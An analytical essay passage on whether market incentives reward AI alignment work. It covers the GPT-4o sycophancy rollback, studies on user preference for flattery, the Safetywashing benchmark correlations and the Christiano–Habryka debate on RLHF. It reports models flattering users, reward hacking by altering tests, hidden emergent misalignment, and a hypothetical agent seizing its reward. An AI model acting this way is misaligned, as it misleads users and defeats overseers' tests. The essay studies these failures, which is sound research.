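By February 2025 AE Studio was taking the argument to policymakers in Washington. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* compares alignment with solar power, which cost $100 a watt in the 1970s, now costs less than $0.30, and undercuts fossil fuels in many regions. It cites Georgetown, Texas, a conservative city that switched to renewable energy because wind and solar were cheaper and their costs more stable. Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, reworked the essay for a defence audience, using the F-16 as the example instead of solar power. In his telling, military leaders first dismissed the lightweight fighter as naive, but air forces around the world later bought it because it performed better, regardless of what they thought of its designers' theories.

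The solar comparison supports a weaker claim than AE Studio needs. The price fell more than 300-fold over about half a century, and the essay partly credits deliberate research and policy support. For much of that time, somebody had to pay a positive tax for clean power. The F-16 comparison is flawed because an air force can see which plane performs better, while a company buying an AI system can see whether it answers well but can't easily see how it would behave in untested situations.

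The essays also list ten papers as evidence that alignment techniques improve performance. The best example is probably Aligner, a small add-on model that corrects another model's answers and makes them more helpful, harmless and honest. But four of the ten are about solving maths, common-sense or planning problems, which a company would work on anyway. Another, the model-merging study by Lin and colleagues, is about reducing a positive tax. The clean-energy essay acknowledges in a footnote that methods like these are "highly unlikely" to be enough for superintelligent systems.

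AE Studio has since added an argument about models that keep learning after release. It argues that RLHF, refusal training and output filters shape a model's behaviour without aligning the underlying model, so later learning could strip them out, whereas alignment that also made the model more capable would survive because each round of improvement would favour it. A keynote talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), independently supports the claim about existing techniques, arguing that many of them, including post-training methods like RLHF, assume a single fixed base model and don't suit one that keeps changing. The claim that alignment would survive is less secure. Training for performance preserves whatever produces the performance, so a model that can keep the skill without the good behaviour may well lose the good behaviour.

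AE Studio would benefit if governments and investors accepted this argument. In its essays, it asks for public funding for neglected alignment research and preferential contracts for companies that use the best alignment methods, and Rosenblatt has said the company intends to incubate alignment start-ups. AE Studio describes its researchers as independent and grant-funded, which removes some commercial pressure, but the company still has an interest in the conclusion.

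### Alignment windfalls and factored cognition

AE Studio's argument depends on companies finding these techniques. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, explains why they might not in its account of "alignment windfalls". It defines a technique as a windfall if a company expects it to help align transformative AI and to improve the company's finances over the next 3 to 12 months, and as a tax if the company expects it to help with alignment but worsen its finances over that period. Both definitions depend on the company's expectations and on a period that may end long before the safety benefit matters.

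The account treats companies as greedy optimisers, which take whichever available step looks most profitable now instead of planning far ahead. Start-ups do this most intensely. Perhaps 90% of them fail completely, but together they try many ideas, and they take legal and reputational risks that larger companies avoid. This makes them good at finding windfalls close to what they already sell, but poor at finding any that need years of research. Companies can only choose options they know about, so the account recommends demonstrating and publicising windfalls to change what they do.

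Elicit's own example is factored cognition, which splits a hard task into small steps that a model can do separately and a person can check. To review the research on a drug, a system might search for studies, select the ones that qualify, extract their results and combine them, much as human reviewers do. A large model that produces the whole answer at once gives a person less to check.

Customers might pay for checks that make the system easier to supervise because the checks also make its answers more accurate. Suppose a review takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The whole review is then right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). If checks catch and fix three-quarters of the errors, each step is right 99.5% of the time and the whole review about 95% of the time.

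The account also counts RLHF and tools for understanding a model's inner workings as windfalls. Its examples of taxes include training an AI not to seek power, since an AI that acquires resources may be worth more to its owner in the short term. The account also has a commercial purpose. It calls Elicit the best existing example of an alignment windfall and ends by advertising jobs there.

### From the first adopter to firms that don't care

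A technique reaches the whole market only if someone discovers it, the first company to use it gains, rivals copy it, and companies with no interest in safety follow. The last two steps can happen almost automatically. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million, the technique costs $5 million, and a company that adopts it alone takes $15 million of business from the other. The table shows what a company earns, in millions of dollars.

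| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company adopts | 95 | 110 |
| Company does not adopt | 85 | 100 |

Each company is $10 million better off adopting, whatever its rival does, so both adopt. Each ends up with $95 million, less than it started with, because both have paid for the technique and neither has won any customers. So a technique can spread through an industry without making the industry richer, as long as customers are willing to switch.

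Now suppose the technique delays releases, and a company that adopts it alone loses $10 million of business to its rival. That company earns $85 million and the rival earns $110 million. If both adopt it, each again earns $95 million. But whatever its rival does, each company earns $15 million more without the technique, so a company that cares only about profit will not adopt it.

A company that cares about safety might adopt the costly technique anyway, and some advocates of AI regulation argue that this can make matters worse. Their argument has four premises:

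- Labs with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their AI for research.
- Labs that follow stricter safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
- Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe than cautious ones.
- Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious labs will adopt more of the standards that safety researchers propose than reckless labs will.

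If all four hold, each costly safeguard slows the careful labs and helps a careless one take the lead. Strong safety research with weak governance would then put a more reckless lab in front than any other combination would. With less research, cautious labs would still lose some time to extra checking, but luck or a single breakthrough could make up for it.

People inside the labs confirm that the pressure exists. In July 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a statement that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Its backers included the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and people at Google and OpenAI.

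How much caution slows a lab is much less certain, and even the argument's proponents consider this perhaps its weakest premise. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect America's race with China by perhaps 1–2%, when America starts with ten times as much computing power. The gaps between leading labs are much smaller, so a small handicap could matter more there. Still, differences in caution don't seem to have ended the parity between leading models so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought in *AI #162* that the persistence of this parity needed explaining.

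The uneven-adoption argument doesn't apply to a technique with a negative tax, at least when no other use of the money pays better. A careful lab that discovers such a technique moves ahead, and a reckless lab can catch up by adopting it, which also makes that lab safer. Both effects favour safety, although the second depends on the reckless lab learning the technique.

### Short horizons and secrecy

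Investors may not wait for a technique that takes years to pay off. Rosenblatt concedes that venture capitalists think less far ahead than they should, even for their own economic interests, and that safety start-ups may do whatever appeals to investors. He also expects a significant increase in "safety-washing", where organisations pretend to solve safety problems. He proposes creating many more safety start-ups, accepting that most will fail, and giving them legal and financial structures that protect their purpose. For example, he has suggested that they might share in the value each creates.

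University researchers have more freedom to pursue unproven ideas and usually publish what they find, but most can't afford to train large models. Automated research might make the search cheaper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI systems found training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of alignment failure while largely preserving general capability. That would bring the alignment tax close to zero, which makes a technique easier to accept but gives a company indifferent to alignment no reason to use it.

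A company that finds an alignment technique that also improves capabilities has a reason to hide it from competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, did not publish many important details of how they trained GPT-4 and Claude 2. When *The case for a negative alignment tax* credited the improvements in OpenAI's o1 to rewarding each step of its reasoning, a commenter pointed out that OpenAI's public documentation neither confirmed nor denied using that method. A rival could therefore see that o1 had improved without knowing which technique to copy.

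Leading models perform about equally well, which suggests that keeping a technique secret doesn't protect a lead for long. But rivals can match a model's performance without rediscovering the technique behind it, and a rival that can see only the product will try to reproduce what customers notice. Secrecy could therefore lead rivals to reproduce a technique's capability gains without its safety benefits.

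### What buyers reward

Whether the first adopter gains anything depends on its customers, who clearly want models that follow instructions and give accurate answers. OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to the base models because it followed instructions better. Elicit says its users stake their reputations on the claims they make, so they can't use an answer that merely sounds plausible. Investors also care about accuracy, at least when a mistake is public. Alphabet briefly lost $100 billion in market value in 2023 after launch adverts for its chatbot contained a factual error.

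This is mostly evidence of demand for reliability. There is less evidence that customers want AI systems to have limits, or that they would pay extra for protection against rare disasters. The account of alignment windfalls expresses the hope that AI companies will one day compete on safety, as Volvo did by advertising airbags and crumple zones for decades. But it argued at the time of publication that the public didn't yet know enough about the issues for this to make commercial sense.

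There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026, and the evidence from government buyers is mixed. AE Studio argues that an unpredictable model is too great a liability in national security. Its work is rated "Awardable" on three US government marketplaces, one for the Pentagon's digital and AI office and two for the research agencies DARPA and IARPA. The rating lets agencies consider the work for contracts, but it doesn't mean any has bought it.

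Refusing contract terms on safety grounds put some of Anthropic's sales at risk. In 2026, during a dispute over those terms, the US government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened to stop federal contractors from using its products. Zvi reported that a judge granted a full preliminary injunction on March 26, in an opinion Zvi called "scathing". A government can evidently want a model that does exactly as it asks and still object to the developer's limits, so for that kind of buyer some parts of alignment have a negative tax and others a positive one.

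### Cheaper substitutes

Customers who pay for an improvement usually don't care how the company achieved it. If another technique brings the same improvement without the safety, it is an alternative use of the money, which is *R* in the adoption inequality. Suppose an alignment technique adds $20 million of value and costs $10 million, while a substitute adds $19 million and costs $6 million. The alignment technique nets $10 million and the substitute nets $13 million. Using both would add little because they bring the same improvement, so the company chooses the substitute even though the alignment technique has a negative tax.

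The obvious substitute for RLHF is training for helpfulness alone. A company would find the safety hard to leave out only if it were inseparable from the capability gain, as AE Studio hopes it is. That condition is difficult to meet, and a technique can seem to meet it until somebody tests its parts separately.

A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* proposed training models on large synthetic (artificially generated) datasets that show either correct human values or very powerful AI systems that always obey people. Companies like OpenAI already had reason to work on synthetic data to increase capability, so the commenter thought selfish companies would accept this proposal more readily than some others.

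OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early tests of a similar idea. Researchers gave models an extra stage of training on documents designed to make them either more or less aligned. The documents affected behaviour in situations close to the training data, but in chat tests both kinds produced similar levels of alignment, higher than in a model without the extra stage. When the models carried out tasks as agents, neither kind made a detectable difference. The researchers remain hopeful about other versions of the method. But if these results hold more widely, a company could use synthetic data to improve capability and leave out the lessons about good values without customers noticing any loss.

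Better models can also substitute for the checks. In the ten-step review, checks raised the share of correct reviews by about 13 percentage points when the model got each step right 98% of the time. If a newer model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the whole review is right 99% of the time without checks. Catching three-quarters of the remaining errors would raise that to about 99.75%, a gain of less than one point. A company that added the checks only for accuracy would have much less reason to keep paying for them.

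## Whether the alignment that sells is the alignment that lowers risk

Customers can judge within weeks whether a model follows instructions. Most of them will never see the failures that worry safety researchers most, because these are rare, hard to recognise or confined to situations that haven't arisen yet. Companies that adopt only the techniques that sell will therefore get one part of alignment and neglect another, and may even end up selling a kind of misalignment that customers enjoy.

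### What a customer can notice

Suppose a business gives a model 10,000 tasks before deciding whether to renew its contract. If a fault has a probability *p* of appearing in each task, the chance that the business sees it at least once in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In an example with invented numbers, a business gives a model 10,000 tasks before the renewal date, and the model has two faults. The first is that it misreads one instruction in a hundred, which costs the business $10 each time. The business will almost certainly notice this, and will lose about $1,000 in total. The second fault appears once in ten million tasks and does $1 billion of damage, nearly all of it to other people. The business has about a 0.1% chance of seeing this fault before the renewal date, but the expected damage from its 10,000 tasks is $1 million.

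A technique that halves the first fault saves the business $500, and the developer can charge for it. A technique that halves the second prevents $500,000 of expected damage, but 999 in 1,000 customers would see no difference, so only the first technique adds much to *V* in the adoption inequality.

Besides rare faults, customers can miss wrong answers that are convincing enough that nobody checks them. Some failures would also occur only in a more capable model, or one with more access to money and computers, so no amount of use today would reveal them.

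The selection starts before a model goes on sale. In RLHF, raters choose the answer that looks better to them. The developer may then test the new model on a sample of users to see whether they like it, and customers later decide whether to pay for it. At each stage people rely on what they can judge on the spot, so if raters miss a fault because the answer looks fine, customers will probably miss it too.

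### Whether RLHF hides failures

RLHF, the main example in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, trains a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad. A commenter on the post argued that someone who then watches the model for such actions will find few, and may wrongly conclude that alignment is going well. If RLHF hides failures and companies favour it because it makes money, the commenter argued, it amounts to a huge positive tax.

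The commenter wanted to judge RLHF by its effects on society instead of by how well a model behaves. For example, a developer could use RLHF to train a moderation model that removes spam accounts. A spammer could use it to train a better spambot, by having raters score how human its messages look and how much the messages make them want to buy the product. The commenter thought the spammer's task was easier.

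The post agreed that RLHF may hide problems from people who could work on them. But it predicted that companies would push ahead with capability anyway, and argued that without RLHF or something similar, leading models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or build a bomb.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, has given a fuller reply to the "covers up problems" objection. He accepts that RLHF won't remove bad behaviour that looks fine. However, researchers still train models without RLHF. They can also train a model with a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. Christiano thinks this makes it much easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading the people who judge it, which is one of the failures most worth studying.

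He also doubts that developers would have found deeper solutions if RLHF had not been available. A company with a problem that RLHF can fix would have used RLHF later, once it became easier, and most such problems also have cruder fixes. He thinks the objection is unreasonably optimistic about how often superficial problems lead people to deep solutions.

Christiano's point about cruder fixes seems right for a competitive industry. A company whose chatbot insults customers needs it to stop by the next release and is unlikely to fund years of basic research first. His point about studying other models is a good answer for researchers who have access to them. But customers and most journalists see only the finished product, so RLHF can still reduce the outside pressure on a company to fix the remaining problems. Christiano rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on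 alignment, and wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when an honest answer would be different. It shows that training on people's approval can create faults as well as hide them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

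OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

The weight given to each signal can determine whether training favours honesty or flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest answer earns 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours honesty. If the main signal has only 60%, the honest answer earns 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery.

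OpenAI's checks before release mostly failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on standard tests and in an A/B test, which compared a small group of users' reactions to the new model with other users' reactions to the old one. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it. The release process included no test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discourages it.

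OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted.

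Every commercial measure OpenAI had before launch favoured the misaligned model. The company saw the mistake after only a weekend of wider use, so severe sycophancy evidently doesn't stay hidden for long, but a milder version might have passed the same tests and stayed in the product. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over this kind of behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It has also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which will help only if users eventually tire of flattery.

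### Whether users prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also responded to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. When the forum had ruled against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

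In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions, according to a 2025 preprint of the research.

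This comparison probably overstates the appeal of sycophancy. The researchers told the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have been reacting against being scolded. A company could offer a more balanced model.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested a more realistic alternative, a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. They had 500 people talk to this chatbot, a sycophantic one and one that challenged their views, without labelling any of them. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who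 preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, which tests whether the appeal wears off. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the sycophantic one consistently found their conversations more helpful, and their sense of being understood grew faster. They also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their social lives away from the chatbot, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. A customer who was less satisfied with their social life would have little reason to blame the chatbot, and would probably give it a good rating. So a company that measured satisfaction over three weeks instead of one conversation could still reward sycophancy.

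A developer that makes its standard model less sycophantic may lose some approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. On a truthfulness test in which a user repeatedly challenged the model's answers, the accurate version scored 81.9%, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

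About 400 people then used these versions either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the baseline. The quality of their finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions, so the accurate version had no visible benefit to make up for the less pleasant conversation. This looks like a positive alignment tax on honesty, although a model that disagreed more tactfully might reduce it.

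### When removing sycophancy pays

Naveed and Fain also found that the two sycophantic versions were no more popular than the baseline. Each study had only about 50 people using each version, so it could easily have missed a small difference, but a larger experiment points the same way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices about investment, charitable giving, public policy and the like. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some talked to a chatbot before deciding, and others decided without one.

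The standard chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if that argument supported the user's leaning. Instructions to be more sycophantic raised that gap to 59 points, and users then found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Demand for using it again also fell, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. This would reconcile most of the experiments. Suppose customers are happiest at 4 on a sycophancy scale from 0 to 10. A company whose model is at 8 can improve its product by bringing it down to 4, so that correction has a negative alignment tax. Going from 4 to 0 would make the model more honest, but customers would like it less. Competition would then remove the worst sycophancy and preserve the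 rest.

The GPT-4o update was probably well above that favourite level, in which case withdrawing it made ChatGPT both safer and better. The withdrawal is a fairly good counter-example to the idea that companies never gain from fixing faults their commercial tests miss. InstructGPT's lower rate of made-up details is another. Customers who don't check the original text can easily miss an invented detail, but they still benefited from more reliable answers. In both cases, someone better placed than the ordinary user could spot the problem. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off with GPT-4o, and InstructGPT's raters could compare its answers with the original text.

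Conlon and Schwardmann found that the standard chatbot, despite its sycophancy, moved people away from their initial leaning on average and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. They think its useful information outweighed its bias. The extra sycophancy reduced this benefit. The result is reassuring about everyday advice, but many of the experiment's tasks were far less personal than the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied.

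Other features that customers like may also make models more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports this effect for warmth. The researchers asked original and warmer models the same questions twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". If a model's error rate were 20% without the belief and 32% with it, they would attribute the 12-point difference to sycophancy. This separates a model that gives in to the user from one that doesn't know the answer. A company could therefore train its chatbot to sound kinder, see better ratings and not realise that it had also made the model more likely to agree with users' mistakes.

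### Faults that pass the customer's own tests

A user who knows about sycophancy can at least look out for it. Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score without doing what the developer wanted the score to measure, can be harder to spot. For instance, a developer might reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model could learn to write working programs, but it could also learn to alter the tests or produce only the answers they check for. A customer who ran those tests would see them pass either way.

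A model that cheats on tests is already a poor product, and a customer who finds out will want it fixed. The greater danger is that the cheating is a sign of wider misbehavior. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in late 2025, linked such cheating to emergent misalignment, in which a model that picks up a narrow bad habit in training also misbehaves in unrelated situations.

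*Conditional misalignment* (2026), which cites the Anthropic study, adds that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that the model behaves well until something in its context triggers the bad behaviour. This is close to the commenter's worry about RLHF, and it is hard for the market to correct. If customers mostly use a model in situations where the remedy works, they will see a repaired product and pay for it.

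The difference between chat and agentic work, in which a model carries out a many-step task with less supervision, could easily be one of these hidden divisions. A developer might do its safety training and testing in conversations and conclude that the model is aligned. In OpenAI's midtraining experiments, the gains in chat tests didn't carry over to agents. This shows that good results in chat are poor evidence about agents, although the experiments weren't about reward hacking. Agents can also do more damage, because they act without a person reading every step.

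### How much of measured safety is capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looks beyond individual faults such as sycophancy and reward hacking and examines which safety properties improve simply because models become more capable. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

First, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put every benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

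Next, they combined the 12 scores into one by principal component analysis. This finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model that does well on one capability test usually does well on the others, so this single combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between chat models. Each model's position along it is its capability score:

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂,

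where each *z* is a rescaled benchmark result and each *w* is the weight that the analysis gives it.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties, this correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

If four models rank the same on safety as on capability, except that the top two are swapped, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. A score of 100% means that the more capable model is always safer, and −100% means that it is always less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

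| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
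| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass a model's limits | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks studied were closely tied to capability. If customers pay for capability, companies will improve their results on these tests without any special effort. Chatbot Arena is particularly relevant because it ranks models by users' votes, which are close to what a company wants to win. Those votes largely tracked capability, so a high ranking is little evidence of whether a model would behave well when nobody was checking.

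The negative correlations are more worrying. More capable chat models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. For these properties, a company that pursues only capability will tend to make its models less safe, so something else has to counteract this. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure a model's tendencies, while ETHICS measures its knowledge. Ren and colleagues suggest that this distinction may matter, but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation each time.

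Even the choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence, while an overconfident one is right 95% of the time but claims 99%. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. In a simple yes-or-no version, the calibrated model gets 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the overconfident one gets 0.04² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.049. The overconfident model scores better because it is more accurate. In the study, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in chat models, compared with only 20.1% for calibration error alone.

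These correlations come from comparing finished models, so they can't isolate what any technique did. The developers with the most computing power may also have done the most safety training, which would make safety and capability rise together even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can test a technique by comparing the same model with and without it, but they object that this comparison is easy to skip once a benchmark becomes popular, because training a larger model is a simpler way to raise the score.

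The models were also much weaker than today's, and at least one of the patterns may have changed. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, they found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. They measured sycophancy differently and ordered models by date instead of capability, so their finding doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. It could mean that developers have been limiting sycophancy as their models improved, or that sycophancy has settled near the level customers prefer.

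A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with capability. A truthful model is safer than an untruthful one in most uses, whatever made it truthful. But the correlation changes what counts as evidence for a negative alignment tax. If a new model scores 10 points higher on a safety benchmark, and its extra capability alone would predict a gain of 9, the alignment technique accounts for only about one point, though a company could sincerely advertise all 10.

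## How alignment work speeds up AI development

Alignment work can speed up AI development in at least five ways. It can make models more capable, bring in revenue that pays for more computing power, and attract new companies to the race. It can also supply other projects with tools and trained staff, and make models reliable enough to do AI research.

Some of this would happen without alignment researchers, so the quantity to estimate is the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier something happens because of their work. Suppose an alignment team invents a technique that earns the industry $500 million a month, and product engineers would have invented it six months later. The team has added $3 billion to the industry's revenue, even if the technique eventually earns $100 billion.

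### Technique, money and people

RLHF is the best-documented case of a direct technical gain, but research into how AI systems fail can also produce gains. In a 2023 online discussion of RLHF, a commenter imagined two researchers who train an agent that gets its reward from a program in its environment. To find out whether the agent will tamper with the program, they have the program penalise anything that looks like preparation for tampering, and the agent leaves it alone. They then also reward exploration, because a future system would probably learn things for no obvious purpose. The agent behaves well for a long time, improves steadily, and then seizes control of its reward in a single episode. The researchers have demonstrated a dangerous failure, but also that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable.

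AI developers already knew about exploration rewards, so that experiment probably wouldn't speed anyone up. Paul Christiano replied that researchers can produce this kind of failure by giving a weak system a motive to misbehave, which doesn't require new capabilities.

The revenue channel probably matters more. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which covers the company's amended filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 from a year earlier. That implies expenses of about $18.8 billion, more than half of its $33.2 billion in revenue. Some of that computing power served existing customers instead of training new models, but a company that sells more can afford more computing power for both.

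A successful product also shows other companies that the market is worth entering. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worried in 2023 that ChatGPT had pushed Google and Microsoft into a race. He considered both companies less careful than the labs then in the lead, and he expected regulation to be much harder to pass once both had committed to the race. Another commenter thought regulation might become easier, since large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Safety researchers can also enter the market themselves. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on safety, founded Anthropic in 2021, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was taking in more than $5 billion a month.

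OpenAI's early alignment work shows how tools and staff spread beyond alignment research. Christiano joined full-time in 2017 to work on RLHF. In 2018, his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply RLHF to language models. The team had to build substantial infrastructure for training these models while others at OpenAI were developing GPT-2. Some members later began using RLHF in products and became a separate team. Christiano thinks the strongest argument that this work did harm is that safety-minded people helped train language models at all, with or without RLHF.

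Information shared for the sake of safety can also help others develop AI faster. Anthropic redacted much of an outside review of how fast its research was progressing. In November 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made the review harder to check.

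### Days, weeks or months

In early 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI, arguing that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Safety researchers were a small share of the people working on AI and weren't trying to speed it up, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small.

He later made what he called a wild guess that, between 2017 and 2020, his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days). He thought this would still put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top 10.

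Habryka was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success, because he believed RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which together had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed at least half of that to RLHF. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by another 50% when UBS analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

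Christiano first called the $10 billion figure "totally unreasonable". He doubted that ChatGPT had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much. He also thought that if Habryka's way of assigning credit were applied to GPT-3, Google's decisions, the existence of OpenAI and everything else, their combined effect would be far larger than the actual change in investment.

Much of this disagreement was about the size of total AI investment. Habryka put the worldwide figure for 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google, which makes $10 billion 2–5% of the total. As a check, he guessed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation depends on how well products do. Product success would then account for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that. He found this believable for the most successful AI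 product up to that time.

Another commenter thought the total was inflated. A company that spent $50 billion on AI would employ about 55,000 people on AI alone, assuming two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary and an average salary of $300,000. The commenter guessed that the big technology companies were investing about $50 billion between them. A lower total makes $10 billion a larger share, but also makes it harder to believe that one product was responsible for so much.

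Christiano conceded a mathematical point in Habryka's favour. Independent influences combine through their squares, so their sizes don't have to add up to the total variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate influences could each be worth $10 billion, because

√(100 × 10²) = 100.

He was then willing to accept an increase of 2–5%, and estimated that it might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If investment doubles every year, an industry that always spends a fraction *x* more than it otherwise would is ahead of schedule by

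ln(1 + *x*) / ln 2 years.

This is about 1.5 weeks for 2% and about 3.7 weeks for 5%. Christiano's estimate is lower, which makes sense because progress also depends on things that money can't buy quickly, such as experienced researchers. He put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT, including effects other than investment, at one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, and so counted for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also thought that the extra investment would probably continue and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. These two reasons have to account for the rest of his estimate.

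The two men's final estimates of ChatGPT's effect differed by roughly a factor of four to eight, and both were guesses. They disagreed more about RLHF. If RLHF accounted for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's figures imply that it brought AGI forward by four to eight weeks. That estimate compares having RLHF with having neither RLHF nor a good substitute. The researchers who developed RLHF had a smaller effect if another method would have worked or if someone else would soon have developed it.

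### Whether supervised training would have been enough

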